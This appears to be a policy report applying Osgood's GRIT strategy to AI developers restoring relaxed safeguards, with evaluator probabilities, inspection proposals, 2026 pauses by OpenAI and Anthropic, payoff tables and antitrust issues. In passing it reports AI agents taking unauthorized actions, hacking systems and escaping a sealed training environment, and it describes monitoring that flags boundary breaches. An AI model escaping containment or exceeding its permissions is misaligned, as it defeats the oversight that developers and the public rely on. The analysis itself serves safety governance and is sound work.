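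These laws make a published promise somewhat better evidence, because a company that breaks it risks a penalty as well as embarrassment. But the penalty is small: New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. Incident reports reveal that a safeguard has failed, but a lack of reports doesn't prove that one is working. The whistleblower protections may be more useful to a rival, because a company that pretends to have restored a safeguard needs every employee who knows otherwise to keep quiet.

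### Inspecting a whole laboratory

State laws can't reassure an American developer about a Chinese one. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would work on site, question staff, and have read-only access to internal messages, code and records of what the chips are doing. Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, argue that these inspections need no new technology, because AI companies already log most of this information. They expect that inspectors could enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

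Inspectors with that much access could probably confirm that a monitoring system was running or that a training run had stopped, but searching one laboratory could not rule out a second one elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja propose looking for hidden projects by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips each country declares, and by checking satellite images and electricity use. This might reveal a large training project, which needs thousands of chips. It would do little to confirm that a filter had been restored, because a filter needs few chips of its own.

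*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that goes further. The treaty would require anyone with more than 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access. Both proposals need the two governments to agree beforehand, whereas GRIT is for rivals that haven't agreed on anything. A government could still open one laboratory to foreign inspectors as a conciliatory step, although neither proposal suggests it.

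### How much a positive report is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability of 0.5 that its rival has truly restored a safeguard. An evaluator checks. If the rival has restored it, the evaluator reports this 90% of the time. If the rival has not, the evaluator wrongly reports restoration 20% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability of restoration after a positive report:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

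After a negative report, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 0.11.

The more reliably a developer can confirm that its rival has restored a safeguard, the larger its next step can be. In the earlier payoffs, a step that restores a fraction *s* of the safeguards loses 2*s* if the rival stays relaxed. If the developer will accept an average loss of at most 0.1 on that step, and *P* is the probability that the rival's restoration is real, then 2*s*(1 − *P*) ≤ 0.1, so *s* ≤ 0.05/(1 − *P*).

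| Check | Positive report if restored | Positive report if not | *P* after a positive report | Largest next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.50 | 10% |
| Weak | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 12.5% |
| The example | 90% | 20% | 0.82 | 27.5% |
| Strong | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 100% |

A weak check is hardly better than none. Even if a strong check would let the developer restore everything at once, the earlier limits on how fast steps should grow still apply, because an exploiter may restore a safeguard honestly while it waits for the developer to take a larger step.

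The chance of missing a restoration also grows with the number of steps. If a rival honestly completes ten steps and the evaluator recognises each with a probability of 0.9, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A developer that stopped at the first negative report would end most honest exchanges early, so it should ask for another check before stopping.

Two positive reports in the example would raise the probability to 0.95, but only if their errors are independent. A cheating rival will choose whichever trick the evaluator is likely to miss. If it shows testers a more careful model than its customers get, the same trick will fool them again when they repeat the test. The rival would find it much harder to fool both outside testers and an embedded evaluator who can see what customers receive.

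A company's power to block a report matters less if rivals know that the check took place. If the company suppresses every negative report, rivals can treat silence as a negative report, and the probability that the company has restored the safeguard falls to 0.11. Rivals who don't know about the check can't infer anything from silence.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies object that checking exposes the information they most need to protect. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Explaining how a filter works helps people get around it. Evaluators are also targets, since they may hold several companies' secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models from it in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they got no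 sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses.

The usual solution is to let the evaluator see everything but publish only its conclusions. This suits GRIT fairly well, because a developer choosing its next step needs to know whether its rival has restored the filter and how well the filter works, but not how the rival built it. Redactions weakened METR's report on the pace of research, but similar ones would do less harm to a finding this simple.

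Cotra gives good reasons for evaluators to publish their evidence as well as their conclusions. Without the evidence, nobody can tell the rigorous evaluators from the friendly ones. Companies also learn to copy each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish, and she says attempts to share evidence privately between them have proved very difficult.

Choussat and Khoja reply that trade secrets are already leaking. Researchers change jobs and publish their work, and a determined government can bribe staff or break into networks. This argument works better for governments than for companies, because a company that suspects foreign spies have some of its secrets will still not want to give the rest to a competitor. Scher and colleagues accept leaks as a real drawback of their treaty, and think that preventing human extinction is worth it. A developer that only wants credit for restoring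 one filter will accept far less leakage.

The objection is weakest for filters on released models, which outsiders can test without entering the company, and strongest for the security of model weights. If an evaluator announces a flaw in a rival's security before the company fixes it, thieves could use it to steal the weights, so the evaluator has to wait. Until the flaw is fixed, other developers can't tell whether the rival failed the check or the check is still under way.

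## Unilateral steps AI developers took in 2026, and how rivals answered

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own work and announced it publicly. Neither called this GRIT, and the steps did not follow a plan. They are still a rough, accidental test of Osgood's idea, because the two rivals acted without an agreement and each could respond to the other's announcements.

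Anthropic began by publishing a paper on 5 June to ask frontier developers to slow down together, The Next Web reports, but it did not pause on its own.

### Pauses that followed security incidents

OpenAI was the first to hold back, in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing, and that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. It also tightened security around its more capable models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) points out that the company's own framework required the slowdown. OpenAI deserves some credit for following an inconvenient rule when other developers had bent theirs, but the slowdown was not a conciliatory step, because OpenAI was already committed to it.

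OpenAI went beyond its framework on 18 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Engineers moved safety research to more secure systems first, and many Astra experiments had to wait until they were moved too.

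OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had focused on the work it considered riskiest, to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to stop the work.

Two weeks later Anthropic revealed a pause of its own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents involving its models. By the time it disclosed the pause, Anthropic had resumed most of the work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic was reacting to its own incidents rather than answering OpenAI. At most, OpenAI's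 openness may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit to the pause.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after an AI agent escaped from the sealed environment where the company was training it. This time OpenAI stopped both training and testing its most capable models.

### Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators

On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). Six days later Amodei published his first essay on pacing. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He now wanted companies to slow down, because AI was speeding up AI research and because the Hugging Face breach had shown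 what a group of misbehaving AI agents could do.

After the breach at a competitor, Amodei wrote that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every company should act as if the breach had been its own. Osgood would probably have approved, because he wanted the initiator to announce a change of policy and avoid threats.

Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei called on governments to make other companies do the same. Osgood might have liked that call less, because he wanted rivals to reciprocate voluntarily. If OpenAI admits evaluators because a law requires it, Anthropic learns little about what OpenAI would do without the law. The public may still be better off, because a company can't quietly drop a safeguard that the law requires.

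In his November essay, Amodei writes that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to his across the industry. Reciprocation has to be an act of restraint by a rival, so the accord doesn't count. If other developers now admit evaluators, it will be hard to tell whether they are responding to Anthropic or trying to please the government.

### The November announcements

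On 22 November OpenAI published its record of loss during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model's loss on a word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the correct next word, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to 1/2, the loss falls to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2.

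Developers could use this score to set a limit, agreeing not to go below a certain perplexity until they had adequate safeguards. But the score depends on the text, and OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which other companies don't have. A developer could also hold its pretraining score steady and keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The figures were still informative, because METR could calculate from them that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

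Eight days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the reasons were to better secure the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

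Some news reports confused this delay with a separate halt to releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's public release. But the passage of the essay reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) is about a model that Anthropic had not begun to pretrain. The halt to general releases that Eadicicco reported is also real. In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic "recently" paused such releases until it could improve the classifiers that catch misuse, and he sets no number of weeks for that pause. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one new model. Customers keep the models they already have, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

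Amodei also announced a trial waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei would like a general rule of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did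 not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Scoring the steps against Osgood's rules

| Act | Announced beforehand? | Taken without waiting for others? | Costly? | Can rivals check it? | Invited an answer? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, disclosed 18 August | No | Yes | Yes, in lost research time | No | No | Anthropic disclosed a pause, made for its own reasons |
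| Anthropic's summer pause, disclosed about 1 September | No | Yes | Yes, several weeks of some training | No | No | None known |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, 12 September | Yes | Yes | Somewhat, since outsiders see its secrets | Yes, when evaluators publish | Yes, through governments | Altman supported independent auditors |
| OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October | No | Yes | Yes, 11 days | No | Not directly | None known |
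| OpenAI's pretraining loss, 22 November | No | Yes | Slightly | Partly | Yes, a shared measure | None known |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, 30 November | Only after it had begun | Yes | Probably | Only from inside | Yes, by example and through new laws | None known |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, 30 November | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Only from inside | Yes, through new laws | None known |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, 30 November | – | No, they need agreement | Not yet | Not yet | Yes | None known |

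The embedded evaluators come closest to the kind of step Osgood proposed. Anthropic announced them in advance, named its first partner six days later and let METR in by the middle of October, so anyone could see that it did what it had promised. The pauses were a bigger sacrifice, but rivals heard about them late and had to rely on the companies' own accounts.

Anthropic's acts also grew, from a paper in June to evaluators in September and a delayed model in November. This resembles Osgood's graduated steps, but the growth had no visible connection to anything OpenAI did. Amodei said he might extend the delay if Anthropic's safety work was not good enough by January. He did not say how Anthropic would respond if OpenAI did or didn't delay a model too, so rivals can't tell what their restraint would gain them.

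### Agreement in words

OpenAI's leaders agreed with much of what Amodei wrote. On the day Amodei's essay came out in September, Altman told Fortune that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and he hinted that a joint plan might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. In September, Altman also told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt common standards for frontier AI.

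Acts that match Anthropic's are much harder to find. OpenAI could have answered by admitting evaluators permanently, delaying its own pretraining or adopting a waiting period. The nearest known match is the three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research looked for holes in OpenAI's monitoring, but that was a one-time project. METR's pilot study of several companies' internal models came months before Amodei's first essay, so it can't have been a response to the essay.

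Osgood didn't require rivals to respond with the same kind of step, so OpenAI's disclosure of its pretraining loss might count as a response. It was voluntary and gave rivals information that a company in a race would normally keep secret. But Pachocki presented it as part of a proposal for shared limits, not as a reply to Anthropic's step on evaluators ten weeks earlier.

Timing alone can't establish that a company was responding to a rival. A company that ignores its rivals and makes announcements like these at random, about once a month, still has about a 37% chance (1 − *e*^(−14/30)) of making at least one in the two weeks after a rival's step. The two companies' statements both appeared on 30 November, so neither was an answer to the other unless the companies had talked beforehand.

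The two companies may also mean different things by a rival's answer. In his theory of the Race to the Top, Amodei thinks rivals copy good practices because recruits and customers prefer careful companies. This is a form of competition and doesn't require more trust between rivals, whereas Osgood's GRIT works by reducing their fear of each other. Amodei admits that his approach works best for the leading company, which speeds up everyone else by staying in the lead. GRIT doesn't require a lead, so a developer in third place can take a small step and invite rivals to answer it.

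### Other reasons to slow down

Three of the four pauses in training followed security incidents, the exception being Anthropic's November delay. A company whose models have just broken into other people's systems has to fix its test environment whether or not it cares what its rivals do. What the signalling models call an exploiter would have paused too, so rivals can learn little from those three pauses about which kind of company they face. Amodei seems to have understood this, because he stressed that no incident had prompted the November delay. That delay is therefore the most informative of the four for a rival trying to judge Anthropic's intentions.

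Both companies were also under political pressure, some of it already law. In June the US government restricted two of Anthropic's most capable models (Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*). In August Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action as OpenAI announced its slowdown (TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*). The Trump administration then began setting up its first system for policing developers of superintelligence (The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*). CyberScoop describes a backlash against AI in November's elections, and the Democrats who won the House had promised to prioritize AI regulation.

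On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The 14-day wait concerns recursive self-improvement, so it may have been a response to the protesters more than an invitation to OpenAI.

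Delayed model releases at Google, Meta or xAI would be even weaker evidence of reciprocation. Companies also delay releases for technical and commercial reasons, so a delay counts as reciprocation only if the company links it to safety and to its rivals' actions. Without that link, a developer following GRIT would be enlarging its next step in response to a missed deadline.

None of this shows that the rivals ignored each other. Kennedy and Khrushchev also had other reasons for what they did in 1963. But their governments went on to match each other's actions, and in April 1964 both announced cuts in the production of material for nuclear bombs. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far responded to each other mostly by publishing essays.

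### Whether any loosened safeguard came back

None of these acts clearly restored a safeguard that a developer had loosened. Anthropic came closest. Until February, its policy contained what Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* describes as a promise to halt new models that outpaced its safety measures. In November, Anthropic did roughly what that promise would have required when it waited because it had decided that its security and alignment were not yet good enough for the next generation of models.

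Anthropic also waited without the evidence about competitors that its current policy requires before it has a duty to delay. This is a real departure from making restraint conditional on competitors, and rivals ought to notice it. But Anthropic restored the practice for only one model, without restoring the promise behind it. Amodei hopes to formalise his voluntary steps over time but has not yet done so, so Anthropic can still begin training in January on its own judgement.

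The work on weight security might restore protection against sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic dropped from its security standard in 2025. But the paragraph announcing the delay mentions only "the security guarding its model weights" and doesn't name any kind of attacker, so it doesn't establish that insiders are covered again.

OpenAI extended monitoring it already had, so this wasn't a restoration either. Perhaps companies find it easier to add a safeguard than to restore one, because people may ask why they dropped the old one. If so, a rival looking for reciprocation should count new safeguards as well as restored ones, as Osgood's open invitation would allow.

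### Too small, or too convenient

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the Race to the Top will raise safety standards high enough. He considers Anthropic's standard "still woefully inadequate" and argues that the company draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, more bluntly calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, since a limit has to specify a number to restrain anyone. OpenAI could reply that it wants other companies and the public to help choose the number, but it could have adopted a provisional one for itself in the meantime.

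The 14-day wait is small, at 16% to 23% of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei thinks the industry needs. In the earlier two-step calculation, a first step of that size made sense for a developer that put the chance that rivals would reciprocate above roughly 13% to 19%, so Anthropic would not need much confidence in its rivals to justify the wait.

The progress lost to the wait depends on how much the new model helps. Going without it for 14 days loses 1.4 days of progress if the model would make research 10% faster, and 14 days if it would double the speed. These speedups are hypothetical, but they show that the wait sacrifices more progress as the danger it addresses becomes more serious. A promise to keep the wait even as that happens would be a much stronger signal than the current trial.

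Amodei defends the six-week delay as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But investors did not seem worried. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, and Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is poor evidence, and the essay contained other news. Still, if investors reward restraint, a developer takes less risk by going first, and its rivals have less reason to see the restraint as a sacrifice.

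OpenAI's own troubles also reduced Anthropic's exposure. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much. OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, compared with 42 for Anthropic, not counting its summer pause, but the two companies' pauses affected different stages of training.

Another commenter, Archimedes, asked how anybody could know that the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and moved its chips to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be egregious, and that somebody inside would reveal it. Dearnaley pointed to the staff transfers, which are harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Both replies have some merit, but an embedded evaluator with access to the training schedule could answer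 Archimedes directly. Anthropic has already let evaluators in, so it would only have to let them publish the answer.

The companies' calls for regulation raise a different suspicion, that the companies want rules to hold back competitors. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. OpenAI argues openly that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and cites its September pause, which it made "at a real competitive cost". But some of Amodei's proposals would be odd choices for a company looking for easy rules. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than any federal one, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on both. Self-interest isn't a flaw in a conciliatory step anyway, since in an assurance game each side restrains itself for its own benefit.

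A commenter called Afterimage defended Amodei, saying he would not be expected to fake a pause now because he would throw away trust in Anthropic for very minor gains. Afterimage made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence, which should worry Amodei's rivals. In the models of step size, the exploiter also cooperates while the stakes are low and waits for the step that matters. A sincere developer would behave the same way until then, so OpenAI can't tell from a six-week delay in 2026 whether it is dealing with a sincere developer or an exploiter.

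## A sequence of steps for restoring safeguards among several developers

OpenAI and Anthropic improvised their restraint in 2026. A developer that wanted to use GRIT deliberately would need to decide in advance which safeguards to restore, in what order, and how to respond to each rival. No published source appears to set out such a programme, so this report constructs one from Osgood's rules, the models, the experiments and the Cold War cases.

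### Safeguards to restore at once

A developer should restore its filters against biological weapons and its weight security immediately, whatever its rivals do, and leave both out of the exchange. GRIT works only if the initiator can recover from misjudging a rival, and a developer can't reverse an engineered epidemic or the theft of a model's weights.

The biological weapons filter looks like an ideal opening step, because a developer gives up little by restoring it and rivals can test it. The developer can announce the filter's return and hope rivals respond, but it should restore the filter without waiting for them. If an unguarded model has a 0.5% chance each quarter of contributing to a catastrophe, the chance over six quarters of waiting is about 3%.

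Restoring such a safeguard brings much of the benefit even if the rival does not follow, at least for accidents, and the developer loses only a few customers. Bargaining over these safeguards would also reward the companies that dropped them, because they would have something to trade.

Weight security takes months to rebuild, so restoring it "at once" can only mean starting now and limiting the danger in the meantime. The developer could let fewer staff access the weights, or delay training a more capable model, as Anthropic did in November.

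### Ranking the rest

The order in this table is a judgement. It puts the steps with the least exposure first, and prefers steps that rivals can see.

| Order | Safeguard | Cost | Can the developer undo it? | Can rivals see it? | Exposure if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Weight security | High, in staff and slower research | Yes, but a theft is permanent | Almost never from outside | Low to moderate |
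| At once | Biological weapons filter | Low | Yes, but the harm may be permanent | Yes | Low |
| 1 | Full test report before each release | Low | Yes, at the next release | Yes | Very low |
| 2 | Outside testing before release | Low to moderate, with some risk of leaks | Yes, at the next release | Yes, if the tester publishes | Low |
| 3 | Misuse filter in one other domain, such as fraud | Moderate, in lost customers | Yes | Yes | Moderate |
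| 4 | Two-week delay in release | Moderate to high | It ends by itself, but the time is gone | The date, though not the reason | High if rivals are close |
| 5 | Delay in training, or in using a new model for research | High | It ends by itself, but the time is gone | Only from inside | High |

A test report alone would be a weak first step, because even an exploiter would match it. The developer could add outside testing to make the step a more useful size. Delays come last because they leave the developer most exposed and because rivals need an evaluator inside the company to confirm the reason for them.

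### What a company keeps in reserve

In Osgood's plan, the government keeps enough missiles to retaliate. A company's equivalent is whatever keeps it solvent and near the frontier if rivals exploit its step. This includes cash, computing contracts, researchers, and products it can sell with their safeguards on. A finished but unreleased model also counts, as long as the company can protect it from theft.

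Before it starts, the company should use this reserve to set a limit on how many steps it will take without reciprocation. If it leads by 12 weeks and decides to keep a lead of at least six, it can accept three two-week delays before another developer reciprocates. A company without a lead would have to set its limit in money. If each restored filter reduces its revenue by 1% and it can spare 3%, it can restore three filters before another developer reciprocates.

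### A sample announcement

Bunn and Holloway give a model for the opening announcement of a GRIT strategy. The United States says that it has taken 50 warheads off its missiles and plans to remove more, that it will not hide the work from satellites, and that Russia is welcome to take similar steps. An AI developer might write something like this:

> On 1 March 2027 we will restore the filter that stops our models from helping with fraud, which we loosened last year. We will restore it for every customer, whatever other companies do. We think people are safer with it, and we want to help rebuild the safeguards our industry has relaxed. An outside evaluator with access to our systems will test the filter on 15 March and publish the result a week later, good or bad. Anyone can test our public models at any time. We invite everyone who builds AI to consider how they could make their own systems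 safer. We are not proposing an agreement or asking anyone to delay a product. We will announce our next decision on 1 June.

The developer commits to a date for its next decision, but not to a particular next step. That gives rivals three months to respond and leaves the developer free to base its next step on what they do. Admitting that it loosened the filter is embarrassing, but rivals probably know already, and the admission makes the change of policy clearer.

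### Answer, silence and exploitation

On each decision date, the developer looks at what every rival has done since the last step:

- **A rival answers.** Once an evaluator or a public test confirms the answer, the developer can make its next step larger, by up to about a fifth. If only some rivals have answered, it repeats the step at the same size.
- **Nobody answers.** The developer keeps what it has restored and takes another step of similar size in a different area. When its losses reach the limit it set, it stops adding steps and explains publicly what would make it start again.
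- **A rival exploits the step**, for example by courting the customers who left, or by faking a restoration of its own. The developer keeps the safeguard, withholds its next step and competes harder on price and features. After a fake, it also demands a stronger check before it counts that rival's next answer.

The last rule departs from GRIT as Bunn and Holloway describe it, in which the initiator may eventually respond to a clearly hostile act in kind. A government that sends its bombers back threatens the rival that provoked it, whereas a developer that switches off a fraud filter mainly harms uninvolved people who will then be defrauded. Switching off the filter could also set off a new cascade of relaxations, since a third company whose policy lets it relax safeguards when a competitor does might cite the missing filter.

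The case for cancelling a step is still serious. In the earlier assurance game, a rival that stays relaxed gets a payoff of 3 while the developer restores its safeguards and 2 once the developer relaxes them again. Cancelling therefore lowers that rival's payoff by 1 and an exploiter's by 3, while withholding the next step lets both keep their gains. Lockwood and Thomas found that full cooperation is easier to reach when players can take back a little cooperation. A board may also refuse to take a step that it knows it can never reverse.

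However, those payoffs leave out the public, which seems a decisive reason not to retaliate by withdrawing filters or testing. Developers can still keep some of the threat by using release delays. A two-week delay ends by itself, so a developer can punish a rival by not repeating it, without switching anything off. The public loses some testing time but keeps every other protection.

### Three developers, six rounds

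Suppose developers A, B and C have all relaxed their safeguards. Every quarter, A holds its new model back for two weeks of outside testing, and B responds with a similar delay. C never reciprocates, so A and B keep their delays at two weeks.

A and B have the earlier assurance-game payoffs, and each delay carries a tenth of them. Against a single rival, a developer would gain 0.2 if the rival matched its delay and lose 0.2 if not. A developer that ignored its rival's delay would gain 0.1. With two rivals, each effect counts in proportion to how much of the competition comes from that rival. Let *w* be C's share of the competition that A and B each face, such as the proportion of their departing customers who would go to C. In each round, A or B gets:

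- if both delay: 0.2(1 − *w*) − 0.2*w* = 0.2 − 0.4*w*
- if it lets the other delay alone: 0.1(1 − *w*)

C attracts customers by never waiting, so its share rises by five percentage points a round.

| Round | C's share | Both delay | One lets the other delay alone | What A and B should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.075 | Continue |
| 2 | 30% | 0.08 | 0.070 | Continue, and start asking for a legal floor |
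| 3 | 35% | 0.06 | 0.065 | Continue if each expects the exchange to last |
| 4 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.060 | Continue if each expects the exchange to last |
| 5 | 45% | 0.02 | 0.055 | Continue only if a law looks likely soon |
| 6 | 50% | 0 | 0.050 | Stop delaying, but keep the other safeguards |

If C stays silent, the game between A and B depends on C's share. Below a third, it is an assurance game, in which each does best by matching the other. Between a third and a half, it is a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer that only the other delay. Above a half, it is deadlock, and both would be better off if neither delayed.

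In rounds 3 to 5, each company has reason to match the other's delay only if it thinks another round is likely enough. Suppose each expects C's share to stay where it is and knows that the other will stop after one missed delay. If the chance of another round is *d*, matching in round 4 is worth 0.04/(1 − *d*) and ignoring is worth 0.06, so matching is worth at least as much when *d* is at least 1/3. The required chance is about 8% in round 3 and 64% in round 5. If both companies can see that C's share is approaching a half, they can also predict the last round in which matching is worthwhile, and matching may break down in rounds 3 to 5.

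A legal floor, a minimum safeguard required of everyone, would force C to match. Each round would then be worth 0.2 to A and B again. Laws take a long time to pass, so A and B should start asking for one by round 2, when the trend in C's share first shows. If they wait until round 6, they will have nothing left to gain from delaying while the law is pending.

If C's share instead stayed at 25%, A and B could continue indefinitely and gain 0.10 a round, half of what they would gain with C's cooperation. If B also stopped reciprocating, A would lose 0.2 a round and should stop at its limit, which was three delays in the earlier example. A real company could only estimate *w*, which would differ between products.

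### Open-weight models and China

C might be a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. It could not restore a filter on models it had already published, but it could reciprocate with its next model, by testing it before publication or by keeping the weights of the most dangerous version private. Open models probably have a large *w* among customers who want a cheap model and a small *w* among those who need the most capable one. Two American developers might therefore be in deadlock over one product and in an assurance game over another.

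The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* argues that Chinese companies could accept a slowdown with little loss. It assumes that they are three to six months behind and release models about monthly, so an extra week or two each quarter would barely change their position. They would also gain if American companies slowed down too, which an American developer may see as a reason to refuse. If a developer has a six-month lead and it alone delays by two weeks, it loses about 8% of that lead, and ten unanswered delays would use up more than three quarters of it.

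Minimum safeguards set by American law could cover what Chinese companies sell in the United States, but not what they train or publish at home, so restraint there depends on governments. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should improve safety both unilaterally and cooperatively. If they are right, the two countries may still be in an assurance game, where reassurance can work.

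In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues for a much bigger step than those in GRIT. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Osgood warned that an opponent may read a large, sudden concession as a loss of nerve. Lifland could reply that small steps won't help if there isn't time for many of them.

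### What a delay buys when leads are short

A six-week delay uses up much of the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. It uses up less of their lead over Chinese models, which is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to the passage of Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym reproduces. Yet the delay may postpone dangerous capabilities only briefly. In Lifland's model, the median postponement from Anthropic's pretraining delay is only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate also leaves out the value of the security work that Anthropic is doing in the meantime.

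Waiting before using a new model for AI research works better. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if developers kept it up as AI took over more of the research, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the estimates rise to about two months for the first and three and a half to five months for the second.

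Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model from the same group to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The shorter wait gains 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting and the longer one 2.1, so a small first step is at least not wasteful. However, even a 126-day delay is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in his September essay. All these estimates depend on one group's modelling and are very uncertain.

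If they are roughly right, a developer should prefer a waiting period to a pretraining delay. But rivals can't see a waiting period from outside, so it should come late in the sequence, after embedded evaluators have arrived.

### Acting alone, agreeing and inviting

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a company that decides on its own to pause has made no agreement, so it faces little legal risk under this section.

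A joint pause is much riskier. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some agreements automatically, including those that simply restrict output. A promise to stop developing products could fall into that group. Safety might not be a defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead also points out that the commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause dependable help to prove that an agreement exists.

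A successful GRIT exchange can look like an agreement even though each company acts alone, since one company announces a step, another answers and the first then does more. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic*, an antitrust lawsuit filed on 18 September, make a similar argument about Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and treats Amodei's September essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's statement that some safety talks would need a government waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

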